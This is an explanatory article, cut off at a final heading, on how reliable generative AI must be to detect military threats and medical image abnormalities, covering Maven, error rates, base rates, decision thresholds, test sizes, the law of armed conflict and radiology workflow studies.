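# How reliable generative AI must be to detect military threats and abnormalities in medical images

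## What is validated reliability, and what does generative AI do in these settings?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content. Hospitals and armed forces have begun to use it in work that requires finding rare and dangerous things in images, such as a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray or a missile launcher in a satellite photograph. Whether it is fit for that work depends on its validated reliability, which is a measured error rate, with its uncertainty, for a stated task, population and set of conditions. Much more of the evidence is public for medicine than for the military.

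In a hospital, for example, a patient who arrives short of breath might have a chest X-ray. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, receives the image and the reason for the examination and drafts a report. The draft might describe a heart of normal size, a clear left lung and a small collapse at the top of the right lung. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, compares the draft with the image, corrects it and signs it. *Generative AI in Medicine* (Shanmugam, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, lists drafting radiology and pathology reports and answering direct questions about an image among the uses of these models.

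The US armed forces look for threats with the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes two layers of AI. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for possible targets and put a labelled yellow box around each, which analysts then check. A large language model, which generates text, analyses these detections. A former technology chief of the programme says it can take in thousands of them, pick out patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. Al-Monitor (2026) points out that it also lets many more people question the platform in ordinary language. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September.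 In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), officials say they process about 6 million pages of text a day with the platform.

It is unclear how much of the target ranking the language model does itself. The Decoder, relaying the Washington Post, reported that Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets in the 2026 war against Iran, gave their coordinates and ordered them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes the usual reading of such reports. According to that article, Claude did not recommend targets directly but served as an interface between Maven's other modules, some of them older than any large language model. The two accounts are compatible, since the Post's claim concerns the whole platform. A summary that puts some detections at the top and leaves others out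 also steers an analyst's attention, even if nobody calls it a recommendation. The formal decision stays with people. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Middle East, as promising that humans will always decide what to shoot and when.

Besides Maven, the Pentagon runs GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to its staff, mostly for memos and slides. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* says that the platform can reportedly analyse drone footage too, and that some officials doubt its results because of invented content.

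### How a detector and a vision-language model produce output

A narrow detector is a model trained to find a fixed list of things. Its developers collect images in which people have marked every launcher or collapsed lung, for example, and train the model to match those marks as closely as possible. In use, the model converts the pixels into numerical features that respond to edges, textures and shapes. For each of many candidate regions, it then computes box coordinates and a score for each item on the list. Software discards boxes that score below a set threshold, merges overlapping boxes and returns the results, such as "launcher, 0.87" with a location. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Many medical detectors return one score for the whole image instead of boxes.

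Shanmugam and colleagues put the difference from generative models this way: a predictive model estimates a label for a given input, while a generative model learns the distribution of the data itself and can therefore produce new examples of it. A vision-language model has two parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a long series of numbers, *v*. A language model takes *v* together with the user's written request, the prompt, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next:

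p(xₙ₊₁ | v, x₁, …, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the prompt and the text so far. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the report is complete. The phrase "no collapsed lung" appears because those words were probable given the image features and the words before them. The probability of those words is different from the probability that the lung is intact, and the basic procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the image.

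A detector can report only what is on its list, whereas a vision-language model can also describe how things in a picture relate to one another. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, calls this "scene understanding" and gives the example that a generative model could suggest why people are running towards an object. He writes that this could, in theory, help to tell civilians from combatants.

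According to CSIS, Maven's language layer works largely from the detectors' output. It therefore inherits their mistakes. If a detector misses a launcher, the launcher won't reach the summary through that output, and a bus mislabeled "military vehicle" will appear in the summary as one.

### Why generative output is harder to test

To test a detector, an evaluator runs it on images with known contents and counts hits, misses and false alarms. The evaluator has to settle some details, such as how much two boxes must overlap to count as a match, but anyone who repeats the test with the same model and images should get nearly the same result.

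A report drafted by generative AI has no answer key to be scored against. It may make a dozen claims about what is present or absent in the image, which different radiologists would word differently. If the lung has collapsed, "Possible small collapse, suggest repeat image" is only half right, and someone has to decide how to score it. *From Military to Healthcare* (Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues, 2023), an ethics paper that compares the two fields, notes that precision and recall, the standard scores for detectors, become difficult to use with generative output and are less likely to reflect human judgement. In April 2025, Boulanin wrote that robust methods were lacking for estimating how often these systems produce untrustworthy output.

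A model can also write different reports for the same X-ray. The software often picks each word partly at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so a second run can mention a finding that the first left out. Developers can turn off most of this randomness, though small numerical differences between runs sometimes remain. An evaluator who runs each case once sees only one of the answers the model might give.

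The wording of the prompt matters because the model computes its output from both the prompt and the image. "Describe this X-ray" and "Is there a collapsed lung?" may produce different findings, and adding a line of patient history may also change them. A test therefore evaluates the model and prompt together, and users who type their own questions are each using a slightly different system.

Finally, the model inside a product can change. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is an extreme example. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying in September that all the Maven work had moved to other suppliers' models "months ago". He added that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. These are impressions of convenience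 and speed. An analyst can infer little about the reliability of Maven with Grok from an error rate measured on Maven with Claude. A routine update from one supplier raises the same problem but attracts less attention. Developers also retrain detectors, but the form of the output stays the same, so testers can still use the old test.

Whether a tool can be validated depends partly on its scope. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) do not object in principle to language models in military decision support. They worry about the all-purpose "battle buddy" shown in early product demonstrations, which identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, proposed plans and sent commands to drones. Evaluators can test a tool for a defined set of tasks, but when a tool accepts any request, users drift into tasks that nobody has tested, and a conversational interface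 encourages them to.

### The vocabulary of error

Seven terms recur in both fields. The examples in the table are invented, as are their numbers.

| Term | Meaning | Chest X-ray | Military imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real cases that the system finds | Drafts mention 92 of 100 collapsed lungs: 92% | The detector marks 70 of 100 launchers: 70% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless cases that the system correctly leaves alone | 950 of 1,000 drafts on patients without a collapsed lung report none: 95% | The detector leaves 950 of 1,000 civilian lorries unmarked: 95% |
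| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are real | 20 of 50 reported collapses are real: 40% | 5 of 50 marked "launchers" are launchers: 10% |
| Hallucination | Output with a claim that the input does not support | The draft describes a chest tube that is not in the image | The summary lists a second launcher that no sensor recorded |
| Omission | A real finding that the output leaves out | The draft covers the pneumonia and skips the collapsed lung | The summary of 300 detections drops the one air-defence radar |
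| Distribution shift | A difference between the data behind a system, or its tests, and the data it meets in use | A tool built on upright X-rays meets patients lying in intensive care | A detector built on desert images meets snow and forest |
| Automation bias | People's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it | A radiologist signs "lungs clear" although the collapse is visible | An analyst confirms "military vehicle" although passengers are boarding a bus |

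Sensitivity measures how well a system detects real cases, and specificity measures how well it rules out harmless ones. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real, also depends on the base rate, or how common the target is among everything examined. When targets are rare, positive predictive value can be low even for a good detector.

Probasco and colleagues illustrate distribution shift by comparing overhead images of Houston with images of Russia and Germany, where the landscape looks quite different from Houston's. They warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in the other two places. Operators cannot always tell when performance declines in this way, because the output looks the same as before.

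In September 2026 CNN, citing four anonymous sources, reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report produced with AI placed nuclear-weapons components on it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also relayed the story. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined it with open sources and classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look. The case concerns text, not images, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was, so it is unclear whether the chatbot invented its claim or misread real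 evidence. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because it put a doubtful claim into a format that commanders are used to trusting.

### Verification, validation and averages

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does its job in real use. Suppose a hospital's contract requires a drafting tool to mention 95% of the collapsed lungs in an agreed set of X-rays and to deliver each draft within 30 seconds. A tool that does both passes verification, but it may still fail validation if the agreed set held only clean, upright images, or if busy radiologists skim the drafts and miss what they leave out. Likewise, a launcher detector can reach its required score on vehicles parked in the open but fail on vehicles under nets.

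The word "validation" causes some confusion because it has several meanings. Machine-learning developers call the data they use to tune a model a "validation set", and CSIS says analysts "validate" a label when they confirm it on screen. An analyst's confirmation is a safeguard for that one detection, but it doesn't provide an error rate unless someone later finds out how often the confirmations were right.

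Average accuracy is a poor substitute for reliability under stated conditions. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, a system that never reports one is right 98% of the time. Averages can also hide poor performance in hard conditions. If nine in ten images are upright, a tool that is right on 98% of those and 70% of bedside images, which usually come from sicker patients, scores about 95% overall.

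A claim of validated reliability would read more like this (the figures are again invented): version 4.1 of a drafting tool, with a fixed prompt, missed 12 of 200 collapsed lungs in consecutive adult emergency X-rays at three hospitals, a miss rate of 6% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 10%. The claim no longer applies if the version, the prompt or the kind of patient changes. A military claim would have to specify the sensor, the terrain, the weather and how the enemy tries to hide. It should also state whether the figure is for the model alone or for the model and its user together, which Probasco and colleagues want commanders to treat as a single system.

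### How the two settings compare

Oniani and colleagues argue that medicine and the military want much the same from generative AI, which is accurate and rapid output under difficult conditions, whether the task is to spot a threat on a complex battlefield or a subtle abnormality in a scan. In both fields, what the system looks for is rare, an error can kill, and a person is responsible for the decision. Operators in either field may trust a system too much and use it where they should not, or trust it too little and ignore it where it would help. The paper attributes both mistakes to operators not knowing what their system can and cannot do. Scale adds to the risk, because hospitals that use the same system are exposed to the same errors.

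The role of the responsible human differs somewhat between the two settings. A radiologist signs a report with the image on the screen. For military targeting, Defense One describes a chain in which intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of sites not to strike, a specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders. Someone late in that chain may never see the original image.

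Unlike a disease, a military adversary can study the detection software. Probasco and colleagues point out that an enemy conceals its most valuable and often rarest equipment and may actively deceive, which leaves few examples for training or testing. Boulanin suggests that generative models might help by producing synthetic training images, but notes that computer-vision researchers disagree about whether such images improve or degrade a detector.

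Ground truth, the correct answer that testers score the output against, is also much easier to get in a hospital. Doctors can order a CT scan, operate, or see the patient again in a month, and researchers can go back through the records to find what a draft missed. An armed force may never learn what was under a camouflage net, especially if it bombed the site, and a launcher that nobody detected leaves no record unless it fires. The problem predates generative AI. Probasco and colleagues cite a review that found few earlier battle-decision models had ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics.

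Secrecy further limits the evidence on military systems. Medical researchers publish error rates that other hospitals can try to reproduce, but the CSIS account of Maven, among the fullest available, had to draw on unpublished Palantir documents, public demonstrations and interviews in a journalist's book. Much of that material comes from people who built, bought or ran the system.

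## How reliable does a detector need to be?

Even if armed forces published all their test results, no one could judge them by a single accuracy figure. A detector that helps a hospital sort its X-rays could, with the same error rates, be useless for choosing targets, because launchers may be much rarer than collapsed lungs and a false alarm can get people killed.

### Why most alarms for rare targets are false

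Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how the positive predictive value (PPV) depends on the base rate, which doctors call prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose that 1% of chest X-rays show a collapsed lung and that a system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 10,000 X-rays, 100 show a collapsed lung, and the system finds 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are real.

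Suppose a military detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity examines 10,000 objects in satellite images, 10 of which are launchers. It would mark 9 launchers and about 100 harmless objects, so about 8% of its alarms would be real, even though its false alarm rate is a fifth of the X-ray system's. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because finding all 10 launchers would raise that figure only to 9%.

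The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For the launchers, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999 and the multiplier is 90, so the odds that an alarm is real are about 1 to 11. For half the alarms to be real, the multiplier has to be 999, which at 90% sensitivity requires a specificity of about 99.91%.

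A detector's alarms are more likely to be real where the condition is more common. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a narrow detector for bleeding inside the skull on 1,315 head CT scans from British hospitals. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the detector. Radiologists confirmed bleeding in 112 scans, or 8.5%. The detector flagged 96 of these and 69 others, so 58% of its alarms were real. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* found bleeding in 38.4% of patients with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma. At the error rates in the British audit, about 90% of alarms would be real among the major-trauma patients, but only about 13% in a population where 1% have a bleed. This assumes that the error rates stay the same, which is doubtful, since badly injured patients probably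 have larger bleeds that are easier to see.

The same arithmetic applies to generative models used as detectors. *HALLMARK* (2026) covers a text task in which language models check for fabricated citations. If 2% of citations were fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's alarms would be correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share would be 9.3%, because it raised far fewer false alarms, although it also found fewer of the fabrications.

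Rarity also makes a system's all-clears look better than they are. In the British audit, 98.6% of the scans that the detector left unflagged had no bleeding, but 91.5% of all scans had none.

### How the cost of errors sets the threshold

An alarm leaves someone with a probability *p* that the target is real and a choice about whether to act. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a real target. Acting does harm only if the target is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

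p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Doctors know this as the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the original version, in which the harm of an error is a difference between outcomes. C_FN is how much worse off a sick patient is without treatment than with it. If the treatment barely works, a miss does little harm and the threshold rises. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

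The cost ratios in this table are invented, but they show how far the threshold can move.

| Decision | Cost of false alarm : cost of miss | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Read a flagged X-ray before the others | 1 : 100 | 1% |
| Strike a parked vehicle that may be a launcher | 20 : 1 | 95% |
| Fire at a possible incoming missile, with no friendly aircraft nearby | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| Fire at a possible incoming missile among friendly aircraft | 1 : 1 | 50% |

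Many false alarms are acceptable in triage, which means deciding which patients or scans come first, because checking each one takes a radiologist a few minutes. A 15% chance that an alarm is real is well above a 1% threshold. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that 40–50% of alarms are false among unselected emergency patients. It calls this manageable because an alert only means that a radiologist reads the scan sooner, but adds that treatment decisions cannot be based on the alert alone.

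However, the harm from a false alarm varies. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports on a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the gullet. When the organisers set the entries to find 90% of cases, many entries gave mostly false alarms. The paper warns that so many false alarms can reduce doctors' trust and lengthen procedures. The fiftieth false alarm of a shift may therefore do more harm than the first, because by then staff have begun to ignore the system.

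A strike is different because nobody can undo it, while a commander who holds fire can often look again. Only 8% of the launcher alarms are real, far below a 95% threshold. A second check with the same error rates, if its mistakes were independent of the first, would leave about eight launchers and one false alarm. That would raise the share of real alarms to 89%, still below the threshold, and the check would miss one more launcher. Independence is also hard to achieve, because a decoy that fools the detector may fool an analyst who looks at the same image, and a language model that summarises the detector's output adds no new observation. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) likewise argues that, for military AI in general, whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations.

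The balance between misses and false alarms changes again for an incoming missile, because a miss may kill the people at the defended site and there is little time for another look. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system worked under these conditions in Iraq in 2003. Patriot is not generative AI, but its use there provides real base rates for threats and friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, and three crew members died.

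Two errors in 41,000 sorties is a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per sortie, yet on these figures two of eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The board also blamed weak data links between air-defence units and a friend-or-foe identification system that "performed very poorly", and it recommended more operator control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of friendly-fire incidents. Automatic fire might still have been the right setting against a large number of incoming missiles. But almost everything in the air over Iraq was friendly, which made each track less likely to be hostile and each wrong shot more harmful.

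Developers can adjust a narrow detector's score threshold to reflect the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Products also differ in how they balance the two. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared three AI services for detecting brain bleeds in routine use, and the most sensitive one had significantly lower specificity than the other two. A report drafted by generative AI has no such threshold to adjust. If it says "possible small collapse", the reader cannot know whether "possible" means a 5% or a 50% chance.

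### How much testing a claim needs

If a system's true miss rate is *p*, the probability that it goes through *n* real cases without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a test with no misses. For small *p*, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant suffered.

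Showing that a system misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs therefore requires testing it on about 300 real cases without a miss. If one scan in 1,000 is positive, a hospital would have to collect about 300,000 unselected scans to find that many. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the exact requirement as 299 trials without a miss for a bound of 1% and about 2,995 for 0.1%. One miss raises the requirement for 1% to 473 cases. Even a system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well below the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss.

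Published studies are often much smaller than this. Pettet and colleagues planned for 100 to 125 bleeds and got 112, so their estimate of 86% sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval of 78 to 92%. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), even large collections of images held only 3 to 21 positive cases of the rarest findings. A system that found all 21 could still have a true miss rate of 13%. Even if all nine of Patriot's engagements were successful, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% against missiles that were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight.

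Testers can collect known positives from an archive instead of waiting for rare cases to turn up. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes another method, which is to test difficult cases more often than they occur and then reweight the results to match normal use. A collapse that nobody noticed at the time will not be labelled as one in an archive, so the collection leans towards obvious cases. Armed forces rarely have such an archive of enemy equipment. Browne and Bailey suggest that a military system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, but the quality of that evidence depends on the quality of the simulation.

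The rule of three also assumes, as Zhao sets out for this kind of test, that the test cases come from the same mix as the cases in use and that their outcomes are independent. Three hundred frames of one launcher in one drone video are closer to one case than to 300. Someone must also judge each outcome correctly. In the British audit, a single radiologist reviewed each scan and could see the AI's result before giving a verdict, which may have made agreement more likely. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a similar warning that "zero events" in a drug trial means little without knowing how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

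The system must also stay the same, so the 300 clean cases may no longer be good evidence after a supplier's update. Engineers have methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next, but these require some reason to believe that the change was small. A hospital that rents access to a supplier's model can rarely give one.

A measured error rate applies only while the mix of cases stays the same, and an adapting enemy can change that mix. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Such faults hardly matter in ordinary use, because reliability depends on how often faults are triggered, not how many there are. But if an enemy learns that a certain pattern of netting hides a launcher, every launcher may soon carry it. A fault that testers met once in 10,000 images would then affect most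 images of launchers, and the old error rate would no longer apply even though the software had not changed.

### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict limits how a commander may trade civilian lives against military gain, whereas the cost formula would allow any rate the commander chose. The law's main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, including any attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify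 that the target is military, to take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts distinction and feasible precautions as binding rules.

None of these articles sets an error rate. States generally read "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, so a commander has to do more when a better check is available. A commander who could have sent a drone for a second look but struck on an alarm with an 8% chance of being correct would struggle to argue that he had done everything feasible. Even a detector whose alarms are 99% reliable would not fulfil the duty, because the duty applies to each attack separately, whereas an error rate describes many attacks. The commander may also have information about a particular vehicle that the detector lacks.

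US law requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. Under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks in its intended use. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. The FDA has no universal minimum sensitivity, although it can set requirements for particular kinds of device. Many imaging products reach the market because their manufacturers show that they are equivalent to an existing product. Because the assessment depends on intended use, the same error rates might be acceptable in a tool that reorders the queue of scans waiting for a doctor but unacceptable in one that decides which scans no doctor will read.

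Doctors also have a professional duty of care. In many countries, courts judge whether a doctor met it by asking what a competent colleague would have done in the same position.

### "At least as good as a human"

Developers and buyers often also judge a detector against human performance. That standard is incomplete until someone specifies which human, how much time that person has, and which cases are used.

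*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* compared a brain-bleed detector with junior radiologists and found that the two together did better than either alone. Junior radiologists are a sensible comparison for a hospital where one of them covers the night shift, but a poor one for a hospital where a specialist in brain imaging reads every scan. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI with radiologists who already had AI help, which is a more demanding test. If a hospital already owns a good detector, a new system has to do better than a doctor using that detector, not just a doctor working alone.

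The human baseline for a detector depends on time and working conditions. A radiologist in a quiet room with no queue will probably miss less than the same radiologist at four in the morning. In targeting, an analyst's accuracy with an hour per image is a different baseline from an operator's with seconds to decide whether to fire.

The choice of test cases affects the measured performance of both radiologists and detectors. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, 1 to 20% of chest X-rays show something abnormal, and long runs of normal images may make radiologists more likely to miss the abnormal ones. A test in which half the images are abnormal may therefore overstate how well radiologists perform in practice. For detectors, Pettet and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same product found about 97% of bleeds in a Swedish stroke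 registry and 82% in a set of Indian scans. Comparing the Swedish figure with radiologists' performance on the Indian scans would not show whether the detector or the radiologists were better.

Even a fair comparison needs many cases. Suppose a system and a group of radiologists both truly find 85% of bleeds. Showing with the usual confidence that the system is at most five percentage points worse would take roughly 600 real bleeds for each, or fewer if both read the same scans. A small study that finds "no significant difference" does not show that the two perform equally well.

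### Failure-rate requirements and AI benchmarks

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject human performance as the standard for military AI. They start from safety engineering, where a society first decides how much harm it will tolerate and engineers then work out how often a system may fail. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year, a level of risk that people already accept in daily life. For individual protective functions, engineers use safety integrity levels. A function at the lowest level may fail 1 to 10% of the times it is needed, and a function at the highest level 0.001 to 0.01%. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence, then has to show that the system stays within its failure limit in a stated setting.

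Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies are replacing this procedure with something weaker. The companies test models on general benchmarks and probe them for harmful output, without a required failure rate or a defined use. Aviation authorities, by contrast, approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements. According to the paper, the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, whose job was to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence, also chose to test general capabilities. Zhao supports the technical part of the argument. Benchmark designers often pick hard tasks to expose weaknesses, so a score does not show how often a model will fail in a particular user's work unless the test can be connected to that work. However, most of the company documents that Khlaaf and West criticise deal with catastrophic risks from AI, so they are better evidence that the meaning of "safety" has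 changed than that the requirement for any particular detector has been lowered.

The opposing view is that a detector should be compared with current human error. If radiologists miss 8% of bleeds and a tool would miss 5%, rejecting the tool because a standard requires 1% leaves more patients harmed. The British bleed detector missed 14%, which is worse than even the lowest safety integrity level allows, but tired radiologists working alone might not meet that level either. Khlaaf and West answer that safety depends on the harm a system does when it fails, not on how well it performs a human task. They add that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a tool with the same average error rate may still introduce new dangers.

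Comparing detectors with humans is most convincing in hospitals, where researchers can test doctors and software on the same scans and a radiologist still reads the images. Zhao's advice to derive a component's requirement from the whole system, including its safeguards, fits this case well. Under that approach, a detector that changes the order in which radiologists read scans could be much less reliable than one whose negative result means that nobody reads the scan.

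In targeting, comparing AI with humans is complicated because AI changes the number of decisions as well as their quality. Suppose that analysts can approve 50 targets a day and get 5% of them wrong, and that a new system lets them approve 500 with 4% wrong. By the usual standard, the system is better than the humans it replaced, but the number of wrong targets has risen from two or three a day to 20.

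## When does speed save lives, and when does it cause errors?

If a system lets the same staff approve ten times as many targets, each target gets a tenth as much attention. That is a reason to slow down, but in some emergencies delay kills people.

### Where minutes count

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and brain tissue keeps dying until blood flows again. Drugs that dissolve the clot work better the earlier a patient gets them. But some strokes are bleeds, which can grow in the first hours and press on healthy tissue. Clot-dissolving drugs make bleeds worse, so doctors need a brain scan before giving these drugs, and someone has to read it quickly and correctly.

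A pneumothorax is air around the lung that makes it collapse. Many are small and heal without treatment, but air trapped under pressure can stop the heart from filling and kill within minutes. Doctors who suspect this treat it without waiting for an X-ray. Reading X-rays faster therefore mainly helps patients whose collapsed lung nobody suspected.

A short-range ballistic missile arrives within minutes of launch. Drones are slower but can come in large numbers. A mobile launcher can drive away after it fires, so any report of its location is soon out of date. Israel National News' *CENTCOM commander* quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in roughly the first 100 hours of the 2026 war, while US forces were still hunting for Iran's remaining mobile launchers.

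### Computing time and the time until someone acts

What matters to a patient is the time from the scan to the treatment:

total delay = computing + waiting in the queue + reading + reaching the treating doctor + treating

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, measured parts of this chain at Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals. They built a small vision-language model that drafts a report for any X-ray, usually in about three seconds. A second program searched the drafts for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed immediate attention. Between February and April 2024, it screened 97,651 X-rays. Its alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, whereas radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. Doubling the model's speed would have shortened those 24.5 minutes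 by a second or two.

The program ran in the background and no clinician saw its alerts, so the 24-minute gap is not a measured benefit. In real use, a radiologist would still have to notice the alert, look at the image and ring the ward, and the patient would then wait for treatment.

Most patients would probably gain little time, since radiologists noted most of the flagged collapses within half an hour. A few could have gained hours. The emergency department sent one patient home because the preliminary reading had missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Another was in hospital with suspected pneumonia, and the team noticed the collapsed lung only when the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray.

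The program raised 78 alerts, about one a day, and 56 of them (72%) were real pneumothoraxes. At that rate, a false alarm delays other patients very little. However, the program flagged only 24 of the 33 cases that met its criteria and led to a call, a sensitivity of 73%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56 to 85%. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had described the collapse as small, suspected or uncertain. A missed case stays in the normal queue, as it would without the program, so the patient would be worse off only if staff began to assume that scans without an alert can wait.

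### How much time drafts save

Huang and colleagues also measured how long radiologists took to write reports when they could start from the model's draft. They compared 11,980 of these reports with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written shortly before they began using the model. The average time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%, though the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. A control group of radiologists without the model showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up in the department is an unlikely explanation. But the study wasn't randomized, and radiologists may have used the drafts more often for simple images.

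Saving half a minute per report makes little difference to the patient whose X-ray is on the screen, but a patient with 20 reports ahead of their own waits nearly ten minutes less.

The faster reports did not seem to be worse. Radiologists rated 800 reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with the model and 16 of those written without it. These results are reassuring about common mistakes, but a dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 reports could easily have gone undetected, because only 400 of the rated reports had used a draft, and a correction requires someone to notice the mistake.

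Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Samir Abboud, who co-wrote the study, as having seen much larger gains of 40 to 50%. Individual radiologists may well achieve that, but hospitals should plan staffing around the average.

Time savings vary widely between studies, partly because some measure only reading time and others measure writing time. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists each reported 50 chest X-rays twice, once with suggestions from a vision-language model. Writing time fell by 7.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the saving on complex reports was larger and statistically significant. Radiologists who accepted more of the suggestions saved more time, up to 27%. Accepting a bad suggestion without checking it saves typing just as accepting a good one does, so the time saved does not show whether the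 suggestions were right. Report quality did not decline in this small test.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the saving came from images in which the AI had found nothing, where reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Saving time on these images is appropriate if the AI is correct, but any image with an abnormality that the AI missed is also in this group, and radiologists spend 18% less time on the group.

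Speed and accuracy can also improve together. The same review describes a study in which AI drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, while radiologists' sensitivity for a widened mediastinum, a possible sign of a torn aorta, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a prospective study, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's images, one with an AI draft and one without. The reports that began as AI drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 versus 4.12). A senior radiologist revised the reports before the hospital used them, so any time the juniors saved did not come from skipping that check.

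### The pace of targeting

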